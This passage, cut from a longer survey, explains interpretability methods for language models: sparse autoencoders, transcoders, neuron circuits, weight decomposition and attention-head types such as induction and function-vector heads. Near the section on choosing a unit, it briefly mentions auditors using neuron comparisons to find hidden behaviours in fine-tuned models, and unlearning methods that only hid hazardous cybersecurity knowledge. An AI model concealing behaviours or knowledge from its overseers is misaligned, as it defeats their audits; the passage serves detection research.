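x̂ = W_dec f + b

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets b and c to make the following quantity small:

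|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The sum penalises large feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two. This is the classic version, and newer ones enforce sparsity in other ways.

In the example with cats and cars, the rows of W_enc would be the three directions, and b and c would be zero. The encoder would turn the stored vector (1, 0) into the feature activations (1, 0, 0), where only the unit for "cat" is active. The decoder would then multiply each activation by its direction and add up the results, which gives back (1, 0).

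Autoencoders for real language models have thousands or millions of features. Researchers describe each feature as they would a neuron, by collecting the text that activates it.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input, also through a small number of active features, so it can stand in for the block's computation. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

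Attention needs a different design because it moves information between positions. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaces all of GPT-2 with one kind of transcoder for queries and keys, another for values and a third for the MLP blocks. About 10 to 20 query or key features are active on each token.

### Reconstruction errors and split features

The approximation x̂ is never exact, and small errors can matter a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

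Many papers made the damage look small by reporting the raw increase in loss, a measure of prediction error. Loss takes more compute to reduce the lower it already is, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

Researchers can add the missing part, x − x̂, back into the model so that it behaves normally. But then some of the model's behaviour depends on an error vector that has no description.

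Another problem is feature splitting. As the number of features grows, a broad feature such as "dog" may split into narrower ones for particular breeds. With enough features, an autoencoder could have one for every training example, which would reproduce the activations perfectly without explaining anything. In a related problem, absorption, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word represents its first letter instead.

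The evidence on splitting is mixed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a larger autoencoder will keep the common features that a smaller one finds and add rarer ones, so a large enough one will contain both "dog" and the breeds. These predictions held for autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. The experiments used two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search, so the result may not carry over to models that generate text, or to transcoders.

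A deeper objection applies even to an autoencoder without errors. If a direction stands for a concept, adding more of it should produce more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks when added separately, but towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so ordinary features may rarely behave this way. But his results show that a direction's effect at one strength is weak evidence about its effect at another.

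### Small circuits of neurons

Neurons did badly in many earlier comparisons with learned features partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix called the down-projection, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, this multiplication turns 14,336 activations into the 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream.

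If one neuron is active, only one number is nonzero before the down-projection, but nearly all 4,096 output coordinates are nonzero after it, because the neuron's output vector has an entry for every coordinate. The activations also form a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared circuits measured before and after the down-projection on subject–verb agreement, using prompts such as "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like" and not "likes". The circuits measured before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller.

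For each of four sentence patterns, the team ranked the neurons using 300 pairs of prompts, kept only the highest-ranked ones (the circuit) active and set the rest to their average activations. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. Faithfulness is calculated like the recovered fraction in activation patching, but with a run in which every neuron is set to its average instead of the altered run. Completeness is the same fraction when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages, and it should be close to 0. A high value means the model can still do the task without the circuit.

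Learned features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when integrated gradients was used to rank them. The difference disappeared with RelP, the gradient method that also did well on the circuit benchmark. RelP holds the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of each activation function at their values for the current prompt, which makes the rest of the calculation simpler to trace backwards.

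RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as a gated neuron does. For the product 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients reduces each credit to 3, so the credits add up to the product, 6.

With this method, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons. The count excludes attention heads, which kept working normally during these tests, so the 200 neurons explain the MLP blocks' part in subject-verb agreement but not how the subject's number reaches the verb.

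Agreement is also a simple behaviour. The team traced a circuit for questions about state capitals too, but acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron that does different things when positive and negative has two.

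He now thinks that he and Olah misread the evidence from InceptionV1. No later neuron takes input from the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to encode the car, and he knows of no published second example. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for specific kinds, but their neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

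*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches the opposite conclusion about AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Combinations of neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those from single neurons. The two results are compatible if the older architecture made single neurons do worse, as Cammarata believes it did in InceptionV1.

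In language models, he attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related responses as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that its responses were unrelated.

It is hard to decide what counts as related. People are good at finding connections, and annotators in Bolukbasi's study found patterns for 82% of random directions. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence than finding a connection afterwards. It would also help to give judges a mixture of text from several neurons and see how often they find a single function in it.

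The 90% figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count, and on whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata says so and calls his essay a working hypothesis. Even with recursive generalization, someone who sees the neuron for "diy" become active still has to look at the text to find out what it is responding to.

### Goodfire's tests and the number of active neurons

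In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They sorted each neuron's activity into modes according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later parts use its output. Two passages about different topics can therefore belong to one mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

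An AI agent then experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which the team tested in several ways. In one test, a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. But the passages in which the neuron was inactive were random text, which made the task much easier than distinguishing the "stop" in "don't stop" from the "stop" in "bus stop".

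In the simulation test, which is harder, the team ablated a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could possibly have repaired. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens.

These tests mostly concern strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. That explains why removing the weakest 92% of activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

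inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many of the most active neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
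| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, a full account of one token in the largest model would take 286,000 lines.

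That doesn't contradict the circuit of 200 neurons for agreement, which covers only the choice between two verb forms. The larger number covers everything the model does to predict ordinary text. The fixed limit may also be stricter for large models. Their loss is lower, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount, and reducing loss by that amount took more compute.

The study also raises doubts about how typical Goodfire's model is. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that a router chooses for each token. Goodfire's team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert's neurons raises the proportion kept to about 18%, though ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12% for the same loss.

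The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only text about cooking, all its neurons will activate most strongly on that text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text. The study didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

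Another open question is whether descriptions of neurons help explain complicated behaviour. testingthewaters suggests comparing a neuron-based explanation of what a model does with reading the prompt. If the explanation doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do in a new situation, accurate descriptions of single neurons are of limited use for safety. Goodfire's tests don't settle this, because they involve predicting the behaviour of neurons, not of the whole model.

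### What neurons add to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focus more on what neurons add to the residual stream than on what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens to read each neuron's output vector as a set of words, then checked these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The researchers were responding to three common objections, the best known of which is that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the score of "John" both when the prompt asks about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron's activation is negative, so its output vector is subtracted, which promotes "John". Someone who studied only the inputs would call this neuron polysemantic, and its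 automatic description doesn't mention "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less.

The finding is compatible with a high rate of unrelated inputs among those that activate the neuron, and which rate matters depends on the task. To predict the effect of ablating the neuron, it is enough to know that it promotes "John". But a monitor that used the neuron to detect discussion of password cracking would raise false alarms on text about the Bible.

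Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is evidence against another objection, that each layer might represent concepts in its own way, making a description from one layer useless in the next.

Researchers had also worried that facts are spread over too many neurons to understand. Making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for related concepts. This suggests that a model could store more facts than it has neurons by combining neurons that each have a clear meaning. For example, there are 161,700 ways to choose three neurons from a hundred.

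### Superposition between the neurons

Even if neurons are mostly free of superposition, it may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

The example with three features shows how this could work. Both stored numbers respond to all three features. But a neuron that has input weights (1, 0) and replaces negative values with zero has an activation of 1 for a cat and 0 for a car or a tree, so it responds to only one of the features.

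Linsefors points out that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons add their outputs to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. She argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more of the network's resources than the compression saves. This argument is mainly about what a network can do with limited resources, so it needs support from measurements of real models.

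Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic, but they also study a problem that would remain if Linsefors were right. Suppose one neuron writes along the "cat" direction, a later one reads along the "car" direction, and the connection between them has a strength of −0.5. Cats then seem to suppress the car neuron. But if cats and cars never appear together, the connection is a side effect of how the network stores features and has no useful role.

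The researchers call such connections interference weights. Anthropic had earlier seen many possible examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where strong connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Someone who reads roles directly from a model's weights may therefore describe connections that the model never uses.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition addresses this problem by dividing the weights into pieces and finding which pieces matter for each input. Each piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output.

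Consider a matrix W that doubles two numbers. Its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and it is the sum of two pieces:

- piece A, with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- piece B, with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

For the input (1, 1), piece A gives (2, 2) and piece B gives (0, 0), so only piece A matters. For the input (1, −1), only piece B matters. If the network uses only these two directions, A and B describe its computation better than the rows do, because each input needs only one piece but both rows.

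Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, learns the pieces and trains another network to estimate a number g, between 0 and 1, for how necessary each piece is on each token.

To check the estimates, VPD multiplies each piece by a number between its g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The model's output should remain almost the same whichever numbers are used. VPD draws some of the numbers at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

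Testing many combinations of removed pieces catches errors that removing all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would miss. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would treat both as unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the score, so VPD counts both as necessary.

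The same requirement should prevent feature splitting. If VPD replaced one broad piece with many narrow copies and marked only one copy as necessary, leaving the others switched on would make the output too large. In practice, VPD used about the same number of pieces when allowed up to eight times as many, whereas transcoders used more features when given room for more.

VPD divided the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 were ever in use, with an average of 205 at each token position. The small number in use is Linsefors's other reason to doubt that neurons are in superposition. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, which is more than all the pieces in use, including those in the attention blocks. If the neurons stored many more mechanisms than there are neurons, VPD should have found more pieces in use. But it might have missed some, and a four-layer model may not be typical.

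The pieces don't yet reproduce the model well. With all of them switched on, the predictions were as good as the original model's had been 82% of the way through its training. With only the pieces that VPD marked as necessary, they were as good as the original's had been 8% to 12% of the way through. Braun and colleagues compare this with a result for GPT-4, where the equivalent figure was 10% after a single layer was replaced with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. VPD does about as well while replacing nearly all the weights, but on a far smaller model.

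The search for damaging combinations also needs a limit. After 20 steps, the model's output had changed moderately, but after 160 it was almost unrelated to the original. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but how much it should withstand is unclear.

One of their examples casts doubt on very small circuits, whatever the unit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six pieces alone raise this to 0.895, so they seem to more than account for the prediction. But when the researchers switched other pieces back on in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the word, but they don't include the parts of the model that keep other words from being predicted instead. A circuit trained to withstand such tests needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell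 to 0.443.

Judge models rated the pieces about as coherent as transcoder features. Some pieces still look polysemantic. One on the route from "princess" to "her" is active on female names and text about women, but also on scientific text.

### Choosing a unit for a task

Neurons are a sensible place to start because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Transluce's researchers recommend comparing every new method for learning features with neurons, using neuron activations measured before the down-projection. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much the extra training has achieved.

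Neurons work well for practical safety tasks, but they aren't the best option for all of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore the better choice for a team with enough labels, while neurons are more useful when nobody has collected examples yet. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

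Neurons also make it easy to compare two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals, neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared only to hide the knowledge.

Pieces of the weights seem better suited to changing a model than to monitoring one, because researchers can edit them directly. Braun and colleagues edited pieces by hand to change how their model predicts emoticons. But Qwen3-32B is nearly 500 times larger than that model, and until someone decomposes a model of its size, researchers will have to use neurons or learned features to study one.

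## Working out what an attention head does

To explain how a model uses "keys" to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", researchers have to find out where its attention heads get information and what they copy. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that researchers can study these two questions separately.

### Where a head gets information and what it copies

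Let x(s) be the rescaled residual stream at position s. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, affect the model only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The current position t gives each position s, up to and including itself, the score

score(t,s) = x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s) / √d

Softmax turns the scores into the weights A(t,s), and researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The value and output matrices combine in the same way, as W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head adds

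Σ A(t,s) W_OV x(s)

to the stream at t. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so in those models W_QK changes with the distance between t and s.

Suppose a model has to continue "Keys beside it" with "are" or "is". At each position, its stream holds three numbers, which record whether the token is a noun, whether it is plural (1) or singular (−1), and whether it is a pronoun. The attention score is 3 times the pronoun number at the current position times the noun number at the other position. W_OV doubles the plural number and drops the other two. At "it", the head computes the following.

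| Token | Stream | Score | Weight | Plural number after W_OV | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.91 | 2 | 1.82 |
| beside | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| it | (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 0.045 | −2 | −0.09 |

The head adds 1.73 to the plural number at "it", which rises from −1 to 0.73. Later parts of the model can use the positive value to favour "are". If W_OV multiplied the plural number by −2 instead of 2, the head would attend to the same positions but push the model towards "is".

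Because the two matrices work separately, a single head can't represent every pattern. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", to help complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The output of W_OV doesn't depend on which of the two words is at the current position, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

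### From an attention map to a tested role

Researchers often start with attention maps, grids that show how much weight each position gives to every other. They make these maps for ordinary text and for repeated sequences of random tokens, where a head can't rely on which words usually go together. Many heads attend to a default position, such as the first token, when nothing in the text matches. The value vectors there tend to be short, so multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector better shows how much the head moves from each position.

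If the maps suggest a role, the next step is to define a score for that role and compute it for every head in the model. The scores show whether the head stands out and often reveal others like it.

The researcher then examines the value-output matrix, W_OV. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other gives a table with a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers usually summarise it. If the head copies tokens, for instance, the table should have large positive entries on the diagonal, where each token affects its own score.

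Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise how much a head copies. An eigenvector of the table is a mixture of tokens that the table only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the scores of the same mixture. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. The measure isn't conclusive, because a table with the rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score.

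The last step is to ablate the head on a task where the suspected role should matter, and on others where it shouldn't.

### Induction heads

The best-understood type of head is the induction head. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head raises the score of the token that followed it last time. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" repeatedly, so at a later "Mrs" an induction head raises the score of "Dursley". This makes the prediction worse when "Mrs Potter" appears for the first time.

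An ordinary head can't do this alone, because it has to find the position whose *preceding* token was "Mrs", and the stream at "Dursley" initially holds only "Dursley". A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back and copies what is there, so the stream at "Dursley" then also contains the information that the preceding token was "Mrs". The induction head computes its keys from this added information and its queries from the current token, so at the next "Mrs" the query matches the key at "Dursley". W_OV then copies "Dursley" into the prediction.

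At least one other arrangement of connections also produces an induction head. In GPT-2, a head in an earlier layer seems to find the previous "Mrs" and copy its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the score of the token it attends to (copying).

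A common score for prefix matching, used by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, takes 50 random tokens r₁ to r₅₀ followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀:

induction score = (1/50) Σ A(r′ᵢ, rᵢ₊₁)

The researchers average the attention weights over the second copy and repeat this for 1,000 random sequences. For example, a three-token sequence repeated once could be "fox lamp green fox lamp green". The head should attend from the second "fox" to the first "lamp", from the second "lamp" to the first "green", and from the second "green" to the second "fox". If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is their average, 0.8.

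Some heads that pass the test do more than repeat text. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier language that corresponded to the next word of the translation. Another head scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. On lists such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same kind.

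Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they measured as how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference rose suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the model now gave the right token roughly 1.5 times the probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't combine two heads, showed neither change.

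To test the connection, the team let each head mix the key at every position with the key one position back:

new k(s) = g · k(s) + (1 − g) · k(s−1)

where the model learns g, a number between 0 and 1. This gives a head the record of the preceding token without any help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small models without MLP blocks, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of it. For large models the evidence was only correlational, as the team said.

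Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how complete the standard description is. In a two-layer model, Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's weights with ones that always pointed exactly one position back, which preserved 99% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. An equally simple rule for the induction head preserved about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens as well as one added another 10%. The short description of an induction head is therefore accurate but incomplete, since even the extended rule leaves out about a quarter of the head's contribution.

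### Other types of head

Researchers have since named many other types. The table describes four, each with the test that identifies it.

| Type | What the head does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of a token that earlier layers already favour and that has appeared in the text | W_OV gives tokens negative scores for themselves, and ablating the head makes the model repeat tokens too confidently |
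| Successor | Raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday" | W_OV ranks the next item above the rest of the series |
| Retrieval | Copies a detail from a long document into the answer | When the model repeats a sentence hidden in the document, the head attends most to the same token that the model is writing |
| Function-vector | Carries information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate | The head's average output helps restore the right answer after someone shuffles the examples' answers |

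In separate 2024 papers, Callum McDougall, Rhys Gould, Wenhao Wu and their colleagues described copy-suppression, successor and retrieval heads respectively. The choice of task can change whether a head looks useful or harmful. A copy-suppression head makes the model's confidence more accurate on ordinary text, but it looks harmful on a task where the right answer is to repeat a word.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the last type in the table. Suppose a prompt lists "hot: cold", "big: small" and "wet: dry" before asking about "fast". Shuffling the answers gives "hot: dry", "big: cold" and "wet: small", and the model no longer has good evidence that it should give opposites. The researcher then replaces one head's output with its average over prompts that demonstrate the task correctly:

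function-vector score = P(right answer, with replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

If the probability of "slow" rises from 5% to 12%, the head's score is 0.07. In the language model GPT-J, the heads with the largest effects attended mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. But several of them showed no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples?

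By 2024, researchers had proposed both induction heads and function-vector heads as the mechanism behind in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, because in most models the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

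The relationship between induction heads and function-vector heads had made earlier ablation studies hard to interpret. Removing the strongest induction heads reduces accuracy on prompts with ten examples, but some of those heads also act as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then ablated function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing only function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

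On Olsson's measure, the drop in error between the 50th and 500th token, the result was reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement came from using one name for two abilities. An induction head helps a model predict names and phrases that recur in a long text, but this helps little with tasks such as giving the opposite of "fast".

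The comparison may still favour function-vector heads somewhat. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps with prompts made of examples. This is close to what the ablation tests, although Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and ablation. The induction score measures only where a head attends on random text.

The two types are also connected through training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from many stages of training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

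Yin and Steinhardt think the simpler induction role may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector role. These heads may instead perform both roles throughout training, with their induction scores falling because their attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely, because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a great deal. Removing induction heads during training would test the first explanation more directly, since ablating them in a finished model can't show whether they were needed earlier.

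### Writers and cancellers

Wang (2026) argues in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that function-vector heads include two groups that work against each other. Wang gave three Pythia models prompts with four labelled pairs of numbers, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", and a fifth pair to label. The models had to infer the rule from the examples, for instance that a pair gets an A if its sum is over 7. In one family of tasks, the rule was a comparison like this one, and in the other it depended on whether a sum was divisible by a certain number.

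Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the examples' labels, and those with the largest contributions overall. Wang then measured how much of the effect of changing the rule each head recovered through its direct route to the output. A head was a "writer" if it recovered at least 5% of the effect, and a "canceller" if it pushed at least 5% in the wrong direction. Across the six combinations of model and task, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks.

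Setting the cancellers' output to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on 500 new prompts for each combination. The smallest model's results on the comparison task show how the groups can mask each other's effects.

| Heads removed | Change in log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.6% |
| Writers | −0.25 | 49.4% |
| Cancellers | +0.29 | 61.4% |
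| Both | 0.00 | 57.6% |

A researcher who removed all 14 heads together and looked only at the log-probabilities would conclude that they do nothing.

The accuracy figures should be read with some caution because the intact models were right only 55–61% of the time on a task with two possible answers. When Wang replaced the writers' output with its average instead of zero, accuracy on the divisibility task rose by 4 to 9 points, although the average log-probability of the right label still fell relative to that of the wrong one. The evidence that the groups push in opposite directions is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much they help or harm the answers. Wang also didn't select these heads by the usual function-vector score, so it is unclear how many of them would count as function-vector heads by that measure.

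A head's label also depends on the task, and a canceller on one task may help on another. In the smallest model, removing the heads labelled cancellers on the comparison task lowered the right answer's score by 1.56 when the model had to give opposites, so they supported the right answer there. On questions about capital cities, the same heads were still suppressive.

### Labelling heads from their weights

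All these tests depend on which prompts a researcher chooses. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tried to avoid the problem by labelling heads from W_OV alone, without running the model. Their method, MAPS, begins with a list of token pairs that share a relation, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo. For each pair, it checks whether the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row of the value-output table:

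relation score = pairs where the second token is in the top k / all pairs

For most relations, k was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counted as performing a relation if it scored at least 15%. This threshold is low, since a head could qualify as a "country to capital" head while missing five capitals out of six.

Elhelo and Geva applied this to 20 relations in six models and tested the labels by removing the highest-scoring heads. The table shows accuracy in Pythia 12B, where they removed up to 150 heads. The last column shows accuracy on other tasks with the same heads removed.

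| Relation | Intact model | Labelled heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Year to the following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% → 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

The evidence strongly supports the labels for capitals and years. The heads that turn "big" into "bigger" evidently do other things too, because removing them also hurt performance on other tasks. Performance often dropped less in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations it still dropped more than in the comparison tests.

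Testing heads against a list of relations can only reveal roles that someone has thought of. Elhelo and Geva also took the 30 tokens whose vectors each head's W_OV enlarged most, listed the five highest-scoring next tokens for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20–60% in the early and last ones. The patterns included capitalising words, completing fragments such as "inhib", and going from one period of time to a longer one, such as from day to month. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

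The 62% is the share of heads with a recognisable pattern in their strongest effects, but much less is known about whether that pattern describes each head's main role. MAPS ignores W_QK, so it can show that a head would turn "France" into "Paris" but not when the head attends to "France". It also misses anything that pairs of single tokens can't express, such as idioms and positions. An induction head would look like a copying head, because the two differ in their queries and keys.

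In Llama-3.1 8B, Elhelo and Geva compared the scores from the weights with the heads' outputs on real prompts. The correlation was above 0.7 for most relations. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the heads could attend to the whole prompt instead of only the word. Many heads also had several labels. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the labelled heads performed relations from more than one category (knowledge, grammar, translation and simple text operations), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

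### Why an attention map isn't enough

An attention map shows A(t,s) but not W_OV, so it doesn't show whether a head promotes a word or suppresses it. It also labels each position with the token there, although the stream at that position may hold information from elsewhere. For example, the map of an induction head shows attention to "Dursley", but the head attends there because the stream at that position records that the previous token was "Mrs". The map of a previous-token head doesn't show that induction depends on it.

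A position with a large attention weight may still contribute little. Wang's cancellers gave 15–29% of their attention to the comma and space that separate items in the prompt, compared with 4–17% for the writers. But for 20 of the 27 cancellers, most of the contribution to the answer came from the numbers and labels in the examples. One canceller got almost all of its negative effect from the labels. When Wang kept its attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors between positions, 82% of the effect disappeared on the comparison task and 52% on the divisibility task.

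The most direct test is to change the attention itself. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, did so in four language models on translations that depend on earlier sentences. For example, German has three words for "it", and the right one depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. To give one position a weight of C, they replace its score with

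log [ C / (1 − C) × Σ exp(other scores) ]

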